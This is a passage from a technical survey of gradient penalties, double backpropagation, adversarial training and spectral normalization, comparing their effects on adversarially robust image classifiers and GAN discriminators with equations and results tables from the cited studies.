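A network can also have a small gradient just because its scores are small. Dividing all the scores by 100 also divides the gradient, the Lipschitz constant $K$ and the correct class's lead $m$ by 100, so the safe distance $m/K$ stays the same. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain why one form of defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, doesn't provide real robustness. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an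 attacker even though adversarial examples still exist nearby.

They also derived a local version of the bound. An image is safe within a budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$m-\omega(\varepsilon)\ge\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m\|_*$$

where $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest error of the linear approximation within that budget. For example, suppose the lead is 0.4, its gradient has a dual norm of 5, and the error within a budget of 0.06 is at most 0.1. The left side is 0.3 and so is the right, so the image is just safe. A gradient penalty reduces only the right side. Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a deep network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, and the bound failed on some test images. In practice it is a guide to robustness and not a certificate.

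### Double backpropagation as a defense

Gradient penalties were used on classifiers before GANs existed, and GAN researchers adopted them in 2017. In 1991 Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun added the squared input gradient of the loss to a network's training objective to improve its accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation, after the two backward passes it needs.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation as a defense and noted its relation to the WGAN-GP penalty. They trained small convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, and compared the method with defensive distillation and one-step adversarial training. When the adversarial examples came from a different network, the penalized networks were the most accurate at large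 perturbation budgets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the one it used in training. But the penalized networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights.

Successful attacks on the penalized networks also looked different. Eleven people viewed digits that an attack had altered until the network gave them a wrong label chosen in advance. For the penalized MNIST network, people agreed with the wrong label 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network, which suggests that the attacker had to change the digit itself. The study was small, and on a related measure the differences had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

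Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty gave at least as much robustness as adversarial training and took slightly over twice the ordinary training time, compared with about three times for adversarial training. But they measured accuracy under one-step attacks, which are too weak to support the conclusion about robustness.

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) tested the same penalty with attacks designed to get around gradient masking. When the loss was too close to zero to give a useful gradient, their attack targeted the second most likely class. It replaced ReLU and max-pooling with smooth functions when computing gradients, and it could start PGD in a direction where the loss curves strongly. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 4/255 (a change of up to 4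 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale).

| Training | Unaltered images | Ordinary PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.65 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75 | 12.80 | 12.79 |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.67 | 65.58 | 64.82 |

The correction hardly changed the penalized network's result, so the network's robustness was real, though far below that of adversarial training. The comparison somewhat understates what the method can do, because the penalized network lost only two points of accuracy on unaltered images, and a stronger penalty might have traded more of that accuracy for robustness.

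### A finite-difference penalty

Double backpropagation is expensive for large networks. Finlay and Oberman replaced it with a finite difference, which they compute as follows:

1. Run an ordinary backward pass to find the input gradient, and divide it by its length to get a direction $d$.
2. Treat $d$ as fixed and compute the loss at $x+hd$, where $h$ is a small step. They used 0.01.
3. Penalize $\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$, which is approximately the squared gradient norm, and update the weights with another ordinary backward pass.

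On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. It resembles the noise approximation that Lin, Xia and colleagues used in place of R1, but it measures the change along the gradient rather than in a random direction. This makes the estimate much less noisy but requires the extra backward pass.

The point $x+hd$ is also the result of a one-step Euclidean attack with budget $h$. The method therefore penalizes the rise in loss under a very small attack, including any part due to curvature. Finlay and Oberman regard this as an advantage because an exact gradient penalty would not reduce the error $\omega$.

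They tested it on CIFAR-10 using ReLU networks and the L1 version of the penalty. To guard against gradient masking, they combined PGD with three other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the best result for each of 1,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
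| Penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

At the smaller budget, the network trained with the stronger penalty came within two points of the PGD-trained network and took half as long to train. At the larger budget, it was 12.7 points behind the network trained for that budget, a wider gap than the roughly 5% that Finlay and Oberman mention. One would expect this pattern from a first-order approximation.

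Finlay and Oberman also trained a network on ImageNet in 34 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty. Under attacks with a max-norm budget of 2/255, the correct label stayed among the network's five best guesses for 47% of images, up from 10%. At 8/255 the figure was only 4%. Its Euclidean penalty was poorly matched to a max-norm attacker. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare it with, so the experiment showed that the method could run at this scale, but not that it was competitive.

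### Smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made that comparison in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They penalized the L1 norm of the loss gradient without squaring it, the form that the first-order argument gives for a max-norm attacker. They computed the penalty by double backpropagation, using only unaltered images. They started from an ImageNet-trained Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions. The table compares their method with training on three-step PGD attacks, with AutoAttack as the test attack and accuracy in percent.

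| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| PGD, three steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as PGD training and reached 92% of PGD's robust accuracy at 4/255. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 at the largest. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that some of that growth may be because the PGD network trained only at 4/255. Increasing the weight of the penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

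This result is much better than Lee and Chandrakasan's, and the activation function seems to be a large part of the reason. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with a smooth alternative, either GeLU or SiLU, and trained each version with the same settings.

| Activation | Penalty, unaltered images | Penalty, AutoAttack at 4/255 | PGD training, unaltered images | PGD training, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
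|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU improved PGD training by about one point and the gradient penalty by 23. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the input gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so gradient descent on a penalty built from it isn't guaranteed to work. PGD training only needs the loss itself, which has no jumps. Finlay and Oberman may have done fairly well with ReLU networks because their penalty uses a finite difference, which measures the change in loss over a short distance and can include what happens beyond a kink. Even in smooth networks, training collapsed without an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and a low initial learning rate.

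The gradient penalty and PGD training produce different networks. On images that it mislabels, the PGD-trained Swin Transformer usually has a large input gradient, while the penalized one often has a small gradient. Robustness also depends on more than the gradient's size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in the image, without restricting their size, and it reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with zero for an ordinary network.

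### Attacking the discriminator during training

The same approximation works for a discriminator. If an attacker may alter each real image to make it look generated, the discriminator's objective on real images becomes

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\log D(x+\delta)\approx\log D(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\log D(x)\|_*$$

This is a gradient penalty on real images with a target of zero, like R1 but with a logarithm and no square. No attacker of this kind corresponds to WGAN-GP's target of 1, because to first order an attack always harms a flatter discriminator less.

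In the Dirac-GAN, the missing square can stop the generator before it reaches the data. Suppose the attacker can move the real point at 0 by up to $\varepsilon$, and the generator's point $\theta$ is less than $\varepsilon$ away. Any slope that lowers the generated point's score lowers the attacked real point's score by more, so the discriminator does best with a slope of zero. The cycling stops, but the generator also stops improving and can end up anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the target. A squared penalty avoids this because it pushes the slope toward zero less strongly as the slope gets smaller, so some slope remains until the generator reaches the data.

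Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, found a similar difference when they trained Dirac-GANs. With a hard limit on how much an attack could change the discriminator's score, training stopped near the equilibrium, and it stopped closer when the limit was tighter. Training converged when they used a squared penalty instead.

Their penalty applies to generated images:

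$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\left(D(G(z))-D(G(z)+v)\right)^2\right]$$

To first order, the score changes by $\varepsilon\|\nabla D\|_*$, so with a Euclidean budget the penalty is R2 up to a constant. Zhou and Krähenbühl also proved that if no small perturbation changes the discriminator's scores much on average, a small change in the generator's output cannot change the generator's objective much. This holds for any of the common GAN losses, not only the Wasserstein loss. A second version of their penalty compares the features in the discriminator's last hidden layer before and after the attack, and they found that this version regularizes more strongly.

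Each combination of loss and regularizer has its own tuned settings. The table shows FID, with a one-step attack in the last two columns. The least-squares loss measures the squared distance between the discriminator's outputs for real and generated images and fixed target values.

| Dataset and loss | None | Noise on images | WGAN-GP penalty | Attack on scores | Attack on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
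| CIFAR-10, original | 34.25 | 32.28 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| CIFAR-10, least-squares | 32.03 | 32.89 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | 41.58 | 49.80 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| CelebA, original | 34.63 | 14.23 | 19.61 | 12.04 | 12.15 |
| CelebA, least-squares | 36.27 | 14.06 | 21.56 | 15.60 | 11.45 |
| CelebA, Wasserstein | 53.50 | 19.41 | 16.12 | 14.16 | 13.40 |

Attacking the features gave a better FID than the WGAN-GP penalty in all six cases, and attacking the scores did so in five. In 55 further set-ups with randomly chosen losses, architectures and learning rates, the feature version ranked first 37 times and the WGAN-GP penalty 11 times. But the penalties also differ in their target, which is 1 for WGAN-GP and 0 for the attack-based penalties. Zhou and Krähenbühl did not include R1 or R2, so the advantage could come entirely from the target rather than the attacks.

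### Attacks on real images

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, argue that the discriminator needs adversarial training on real images. Ordinary GAN training already includes a kind of adversarial training on generated images, because each generator update moves them along the discriminator's gradient, much as a one-step attack would. The resemblance is partial, since the generator can make only the changes its weights allow.

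AS-GAN updates the discriminator on unaltered images, then again after perturbing the real ones with a one-step attack. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, FID for a DCGAN fell from 28.05 to 25.50 on CIFAR-10 and from 20.45 to 10.90 on CelebA. For a residual network that had failed on bedroom photographs, FID fell from 175.70 to 45.96. The discriminator also became more robust by the measure used for classifiers, with its accuracy on real images under a one-step attack rising from 50% to 93%.

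Attack budgets between 0.5/255 and 3/255 improved results on CIFAR-10, but larger ones made them worse than with no attack. Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator learning to accept degraded images as real. Larger budgets should also hurt in the Dirac-GAN, since they let the generator stop further from the data.

They also replaced the attack with Gaussian noise, which gave a slightly worse FID than the baseline, and concluded that the direction of the perturbation matters. That is probably right, but the test favors the attack because the noise was also a far weaker regularizer. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a max-norm attack can change the score up to about 55 times as much as typical noise of the same size per pixel.

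Liu and Hsieh, in *Rob-GAN*, tried to improve the generator and a classifier together. Their discriminator has one output for whether an image is real or generated and another for its class. They used PGD to perturb every real image before passing it to the discriminator. After GAN training, they fine-tuned the class output on perturbed real and generated images. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, the generator exceeded the final Inception score of SN-GAN, a GAN with spectral normalization, within 25 epochs at 64 by 64 pixels and within 50 at 128 by 128.

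The table shows the classifier's percent accuracy under PGD. Liu and Hsieh scaled brightness from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.04 is about 5 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | No attack | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.04 | Budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 81.45 | 69.15 | 53.74 | 23.58 |
| Rob-GAN with fine-tuning | 81.1 | 70.41 | 57.43 | 30.25 |

Both classifiers were trained on PGD attacks, so the attacks do not explain the difference. Liu and Hsieh attribute it to the additional training images from the generator. They had found that adversarial training keeps the loss gradient small on training images, but the gradient continues to grow on test images. Generated images fill in some of the space between the training examples.

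Their explanation for why the generator learns faster is less convincing. They show that if the discriminator is flatter, the generator must change its weights more to turn a rejected image into an accepted one, and they infer that the generator learns faster as a result. However, the inequality only gives a minimum size for this change. It doesn't show that a larger change brings the generator closer to the data.

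PGD made Rob-GAN too slow for the full ImageNet dataset. *Improving the Speed and Quality of GAN by Adversarial Training* (Zhong, Liu and Hsieh, 2020) introduced FastGAN, which reduces computation by taking the image gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass. It updates the perturbation and the discriminator together and carries the perturbation over to the next step. FastGAN trained on ImageNet with only two to four graphics cards and without spectral normalization, attention layers or separate learning rates for the two networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had better FID and Inception scores than SN-GAN and Rob-GAN. Zhong and colleagues also changed the loss, for instance to encourage variety within each class, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

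*A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2020) attacks both real and generated images. The attack moves each image's score toward the average score of the other kind, with a step proportional to the gradient. For a real image that scores higher than the average generated one, this gives a squared gradient penalty with a target of zero. If the real image scores lower, the attack raises its score, and to first order the penalty becomes a reward for a steeper discriminator. Unlike an ordinary gradient penalty, the regularization therefore relaxes where the discriminator is wrong. It improved the FID of SSGAN, whose discriminator also learns a self-supervised task, by 10.5% to 13.2% on three datasets.

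### The same regularizer for different reasons

Robust classifiers and adversarially trained discriminators have the same first-order penalty in common. That does not mean the penalty does the same job in both. Zhong and colleagues offer the most specific account of its effect on GANs, by comparing FastGAN with an optimizer called Follow-the-Ridge. This optimizer corrects the discriminator's weights for each generator move, which reduces rotation. The main term of a simplified correction is

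$$\left(\nabla_w\nabla_x D\right)\nabla_x D$$

where $w$ stands for the discriminator's weights. This is also the weight gradient of $\frac12\|\nabla_x D\|^2$, the quantity in R1 and R2. In the Dirac-GAN it equals $\psi$, so subtracting a multiple of it gives the same damping that turned the circle into an inward spiral. The match with FastGAN itself is looser. It requires a gradient of length 1, and it concerns generated images, whereas FastGAN perturbs only real ones.

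A gradient penalty helps a classifier by flattening the loss around each input, so an attacker can raise the loss less within the perturbation budget. In GAN training the penalty also damps rotation in the training dynamics, but a classifier trained against a fresh attack at every step has little rotation to damp.

Stronger attacks are essential for training robust classifiers but make little difference for discriminators. Mądry and colleagues found that training on one-step attacks can leave a classifier with no robustness to PGD. With the original GAN loss on CIFAR-10, Zhou and Krähenbühl got an FID of 23.94 from a one-step sign attack and 26.00 from PGD. In AS-GAN, going from one step to four lowered FID only from 25.50 to 24.99, and twelve steps gave 25.12 but took three times as long to train. The generator follows the discriminator's gradient in small steps, so it benefits from a moderate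 slope nearby but gains little from protecting the discriminator against the worst point in a larger region.

The AS-GAN attack also added little to a GAN that already had a gradient penalty, lowering the FID of WGAN-GP from 37.22 to 36.62. This suggests that the attack and the penalty have largely the same effect. None of these experiments tested this directly by comparing an attacked discriminator with one trained using R1 or R2 at a matched strength. Until one does, smoothness is enough to explain the gains in image quality.

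## Spectral normalization in GANs and in adversarial training

A gradient penalty flattens a network only around the points where it measures the gradient. Spectral normalization acts on the weights instead, so it affects the network's response to every input. It divides each weight matrix $W$ by an estimate of its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value:

$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)},\qquad \sigma(W)=\max_{h\neq 0}\frac{\|Wh\|}{\|h\|}$$

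The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, so it is the layer's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. A layer with a spectral norm of 1 cannot increase the distance between two inputs. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to stabilize GAN discriminators.

### Power iteration

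Computing every singular value of every matrix at each update would be slow. Miyato and colleagues instead estimated the largest one by power iteration. For each layer, the method stores a vector $u$ of length 1, and one iteration has three steps:

1. Multiply $u$ by $W^\top$ and rescale the result to length 1. Call it $v$.
2. Multiply $v$ by $W$ and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new $u$.
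3. Estimate the spectral norm as $u^\top Wv$.

Each multiplication stretches one direction more than the others, so the vectors gradually turn toward it. For example, the matrix $W=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ has a spectral norm of 3. Starting from $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the first iteration gives $v=(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$ and $u=(9,1)/\sqrt{82}$, and the estimate is $\sqrt{8.2}$, or about 2.86. After the second iteration, $u$ points along $(81,1)$ and the estimate is 2.998. Each iteration makes the second component of $u$ nine times smaller relative to the first.

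Miyato and colleagues ran only one iteration per training update, starting from the $u$ left over from the previous update. This works because a single update changes the weights very little. Suppose that after the first iteration above, a gradient step changes the matrix to $\mathrm{diag}(3.01,1)$. One iteration from the stored vector gives an estimate of 3.008, while starting again from the original vector would give 2.87. Training therefore spreads one long power iteration over many updates and adds almost no computation to each.

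The estimated spectral norm can never exceed the true one, so the normalized matrix usually has a norm slightly above 1. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ has norm 3, and dividing it by an estimate of 2.86 leaves a norm of 1.05. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues measured norms mostly between 1 and 1.05, although two of the seven convolutional layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training.

Backpropagation runs through the division as well, which changes the weight gradient to

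$$\frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\left(g-\lambda\,u v^\top\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the normalized weights, and $\lambda$ measures how much the objective would change if the layer's whole output were larger. When the discriminator would gain from a larger output, $\lambda$ is positive, and the second term holds back growth in the direction that the layer already stretches most.

### The bound on the whole network

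Common activation functions such as ReLU have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ with $L$ layers is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms:

$$\|f\|_{\text{Lip}}\le\prod_{l=1}^{L}\sigma(W^l)$$

If every layer has norm 1, the bound is also 1. But a network reaches the bound only if some difference between two inputs, as it passes through the network, lies along the direction that each layer stretches most. The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,1)$ both have norm 1, yet applying one after the other shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length. ReLU units can shrink differences further by replacing negative values with zero.

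The gap between the bound of 1 and the network's actual Lipschitz constant tends to widen with depth. Wu, Shuai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* that adding a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot raise the network's constant. They also trained spectrally normalized discriminators on CIFAR-10 and recorded the largest input gradient over 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. It was far below 1, and it fell as they increased the number of layers from three to nine. A sample can miss inputs with larger gradients, but the generator only uses the discriminator's gradients around its own images.

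Convolutional layers introduce an error in the other direction. Miyato and colleagues reshaped each convolution kernel into a matrix and normalized that matrix, which ignores that a convolution applies the kernel at many overlapping positions. For example, a 3 by 3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3 has a norm of 1 when written as a single row, but applied to an image of constant brightness, it triples every value away from the edges. The product bound of 1 therefore doesn't strictly hold for their discriminators, and a robustness certificate would require the convolution's true norm.

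### Results on image generation

Miyato and colleagues compared seven ways to constrain a discriminator, using the same convolutional architecture and the best of six optimizer settings for each. The table shows FID on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a more varied set of photographs at 48 by 48 pixels. Layer normalization rescales each image's features by the mean and spread of those features, and weight normalization gives every row of a weight matrix the same length. Orthonormal regularization pushes all of a weight matrix's singular values toward 1.

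| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Batch normalization | 56.3 | – |
| Layer normalization | 33.9 | 75.6 |
| Weight normalization | 34.7 | 73.4 |
| Orthonormal regularization | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalization | 29.3 | 53.1 |

Orthonormal regularization was slightly better than spectral normalization on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on STL-10. Spectral normalization did better when Miyato and colleagues switched to residual networks and a hinge loss, with an FID of 21.7 against 23.8 on CIFAR-10 and 40.1 against 42.4 on STL-10. It also still worked at high learning rates and momentum, where WGAN-GP failed to train good GANs.

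Miyato and colleagues attribute the poor results of weight normalization to the small number of features it lets the discriminator use. In a 2 by 2 matrix with rows of length 1, the squared singular values add up to 2. The matrix can stretch an input the most, by $\sqrt2$, when the two rows are identical, but then the second singular value is 0 and the layer passes on only one feature. Spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value, so both can equal 1. In the trained discriminators, weight clipping and weight normalization concentrated the singular values of the early layers on a few directions, while spectral normalization left them more evenly spread. Orthonormal regularization makes the discriminator use every direction, including unhelpful ones. When Miyato and colleagues widened the final layer, results worsened with orthonormal regularization but not with spectral normalization.

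The most demanding test was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes at 128 by 128 pixels. GANs with no normalization or with layer normalization collapsed at the start. The GAN with orthonormal regularization stopped improving after about 20,000 updates, while the one with spectral normalization kept improving and reached an Inception score of 21.1. It also produced more varied images within each class than AC-GAN, an earlier class-conditional GAN. The average similarity between two images of the same class was 0.101, compared with about 0.25 for AC-GAN.

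### A comparison of losses, penalties and normalizations

Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, tested whether such results depended on tuning. They used photographs of faces and bedrooms at 128 by 128 pixels, starting from a residual network with the non-saturating loss. For each method they tried 24 combinations of settings from earlier publications and up to 240 more from an automated search. They looked at the FIDs of the best 5% of models and at how good a result a developer could expect after trying a given number of settings.

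Spectral normalization improved image quality and took less computation than the WGAN-GP penalty, though no method made training fully stable. In one comparison, a developer would have to try at least six settings with the gradient penalty to get an FID below 100, but could get a better result by trying two with spectral normalization. The penalty helped in some cases, but its strength was hard to tune, and it worked better with five discriminator updates per generator update.

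Changing the loss or the architecture did not alter the ranking much. Spectral normalization also improved results with the Wasserstein and least-squares losses, and with a DCGAN-like network. Kurach and colleagues recommend the non-saturating loss with spectral normalization as the default for a new dataset, and suggest adding a gradient penalty if there is enough computation to tune it. Adding the penalty improved results further, which they attribute partly to spectral normalization's inexact treatment of convolutions. They did not test R1, the penalty NVIDIA chose for StyleGAN, so the study doesn't establish whether spectral normalization is better than R1.

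Adding batch normalization to the discriminator made results worse, as it did in the table above. Kurach and colleagues do not explain why, but one likely reason is that batch normalization divides each feature by its standard deviation across the batch. If that deviation is 0.01, the layer multiplies differences between images by 100, so the discriminator's output can change sharply with its input even when its weights are small. Another likely reason is that batch normalization makes the output for each image depend on the other images in the batch, which led Gulrajani and colleagues to remove it from their critic. Neither objection applies in the same way to the generator, where Miyato and colleagues and Kurach and colleagues both kept batch normalization.

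FIDs from different papers are not directly comparable. Kurach and colleagues warn that small differences in the calculation can shift the result by more than 10%. When Wu and colleagues reimplemented the residual SN-GAN on CIFAR-10, they got an FID of 16.59, compared with the published 21.7.

### Exploding and vanishing gradients

A Lipschitz constraint limits the gradient with respect to the input, but Lin, Sekar and Fanti argue in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (2020) that much of spectral normalization's success comes from its effect on the gradient used to update the discriminator's weights.

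Lin, Sekar and Fanti proved that if every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activations have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to any layer's weights has norm at most $\|x\|$, the norm of the input. For all $L$ layers together, the bound is $\sqrt L\,\|x\|$. Constraining only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network would not guarantee this. For example, the network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ has slope 1 when $w_1=100$ and $w_2=0.01$, but its gradient with respect to $w_2$ is $100x$. If both weights are 1, the slope is the same and both gradients are $x$. Under assumptions that roughly held in their experiments, they also proved that equal norms in all layers give the smallest overall weight gradient.

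Spectral normalization also keeps gradients from vanishing. A standard rule for initializing networks, published by LeCun and colleagues in 1998, gives each weight a variance of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, their weighted sum also has a variance of 1, so signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. Lin, Sekar and Fanti proved that dividing a random $m$ by $n$ matrix by its spectral norm gives its entries a variance of at most $1/\max(m,n)$. For normally distributed weights, the variance is within a logarithmic factor of this limit. LeCun's rule applies only at the start of training, but in Lin, Sekar and Fanti's experiments, spectral normalization kept the variance within this limit throughout. Without it, the variance rose, the gradients shrank and the images got worse.

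This account explains why the inexact treatment of convolutions worked so well. The longer side of the reshaped kernel is usually the number of inputs to each unit, so normalizing that matrix gives roughly the variance that LeCun's rule requires. The convolution's true norm is larger, and dividing by it makes the weights too small. When Lin, Sekar and Fanti divided by the true norm on CIFAR-10, gradients vanished and the Inception score was poor. Multiplying those weights by 1.75 brought both back to about the level of the original method. Over seven layers, a factor of 1.75 per layer compounds to about 50, so a modest error in each layer is enough to keep a discriminator from training.

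Lin, Sekar and Fanti then adjusted spectral normalization to control gradients in both directions. Their version averages the spectral norms of two ways of reshaping the kernel and multiplies the normalized weights by a tuned constant. FID fell from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. Without the constant, the ImageNet model had vanishing gradients and an FID of 265. These results suggest that the scale of the weights matters, but they say that gradient control is probably not the only reason spectral normalization works.

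### The reported collapse with a Wasserstein loss

Wu and colleagues report that GANs that combine spectral normalization with a Wasserstein loss tend to collapse. They attribute this to the product of the layers' spectral norms being a loose upper bound on the critic's slope. The critics they measured had slopes well below the optimal value of 1, and the corresponding generators had low Inception scores.

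Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform change in the scale of the generator's gradient, so a small slope is not a complete explanation. Wu and colleagues also argue that limiting every layer reduces the range of functions the critic can represent, so it can't approximate the Wasserstein distance. But Stanczuk and colleagues found that successful WGAN critics don't approximate that distance well either.

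Kurach and colleagues found that spectral normalization improved GANs trained with the Wasserstein loss on both of their datasets, which is evidence against a general incompatibility. But they looked at only the best 5% of models, so their results would not show frequent collapses at other settings. The combination is probably fragile but usable. Developers can also use the hinge loss, which has the same gradients as the Wasserstein loss while scores stay between −1 and 1. A sample stops affecting the discriminator's updates once its score is above 1 if it is real, or below −1 if it is generated.

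Wu and colleagues' own remedy normalizes the discriminator's output instead of its layers:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|+|f(x)|}$$

For networks with piecewise linear activations, the gradient of $\hat f$ has a norm of at most 1, whatever the individual layers' weights. Replacing spectral normalization with this method in the discriminator of BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN, lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 14.73 to 10.05, although Wu and colleagues also doubled the discriminator's learning rate. Training was slower, at 6.5 discriminator updates per second, compared with 14.4 for spectral normalization and 15.7 for no constraint.

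### From classifiers to GANs and back

Spectral normalization came from supervised learning. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, wanted networks to do better on new data, and reasoned that a network that is less sensitive to small input changes should generalize better. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

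$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l\sigma(W^l)^2$$

Networks trained with this penalty generalized better than those trained with the other methods the two researchers tested. The following year, they and others published the GAN method, which uses the same power iteration.

The penalty and the normalization change a matrix differently. For $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, a gradient step on the penalty reduces only the entry 3, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$, and the training loss can increase it again. Normalization divides both entries by 3, so the largest singular value is 1 regardless of the training loss.

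Farnia, Zhang and Tse then brought normalization back to classifiers, this time for adversarial training. They addressed the tendency of adversarially trained networks to fit their training examples almost perfectly but do far worse on test examples under the same attack. Later researchers studied a form of this problem as robust overfitting.

Their theory gives an upper limit on the gap between training and test performance. For a one-step attack with a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, the main term of the limit for ordinary training is multiplied by roughly

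$$1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|\right)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|$$

where $\|W_i\|$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, $d$ is the number of layers and $\kappa$ is the smallest input gradient of the loss. The expression grows very quickly with the norms. In a five-layer network, the factor that multiplies $\varepsilon/\kappa$ is 1,984 if every norm is 2, but only 5 if every norm is 1. Flattening the network can also reduce $\kappa$, which offsets part of the improvement. The theorem requires smooth activations, so it does not cover ReLU networks, but Farnia and colleagues found similar performance with both kinds.

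### Two changes for classifiers

Farnia and colleagues changed the GAN method in two ways. They used a looser constraint, which limits each layer's norm to a chosen value $\beta$ without forcing it to equal that value:

$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\max(1,\;\sigma(W)/\beta)}$$

With $\beta=1.6$, a matrix with norm 3 is scaled down to norm 1.6, while one with norm 1 stays as it is. Farnia and colleagues found that this made supervised training faster. $\beta$ also limits how steep the classifier can be, and they chose it from four to six values using 500 validation images.

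The other change was to use the true spectral norm of each convolution. Power iteration needs only multiplication by $W$ and $W^\top$, so they replaced these with the convolution and the transposed convolution, which deep-learning software already provides. The resulting norm accounts for the stride and the padding at the image's edges.

To compare the two methods, they trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD and a target norm of 1.6. The two convolutional layers ended up with true norms of 7.72 and 7.45 under the original method, and 1.60 each under the corrected one. Validation accuracy under attack was 48% without normalization, 55% with the original method and 60% with the corrected one. Normalizing by the exact norm, which had stalled GAN discriminators, therefore helped this classifier. Being able to tune the target norm may be part of the reason, since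 Lin, Sekar and Fanti also had to rescale the exact version before it worked in a GAN.

### Results across 42 combinations

Farnia and colleagues tested 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. Ten used ordinary training. The other 32 used adversarial training, with one-step attacks, 15-step PGD or the Wasserstein risk minimization of Sinha and colleagues. Most attacks had a Euclidean budget equal to 5% of the average image's length. The table shows accuracy in percent under the attack used in training, for some of the Euclidean cases. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, and SN stands for spectral normalization.

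| Dataset and network | Attack | Training images | Test images | Training images, SN | Test images, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | One-step | 98 | 54 | 93 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGD | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Wasserstein | 100 | 61 | 76 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | PGD | 99 | 53 | 100 | 58 |
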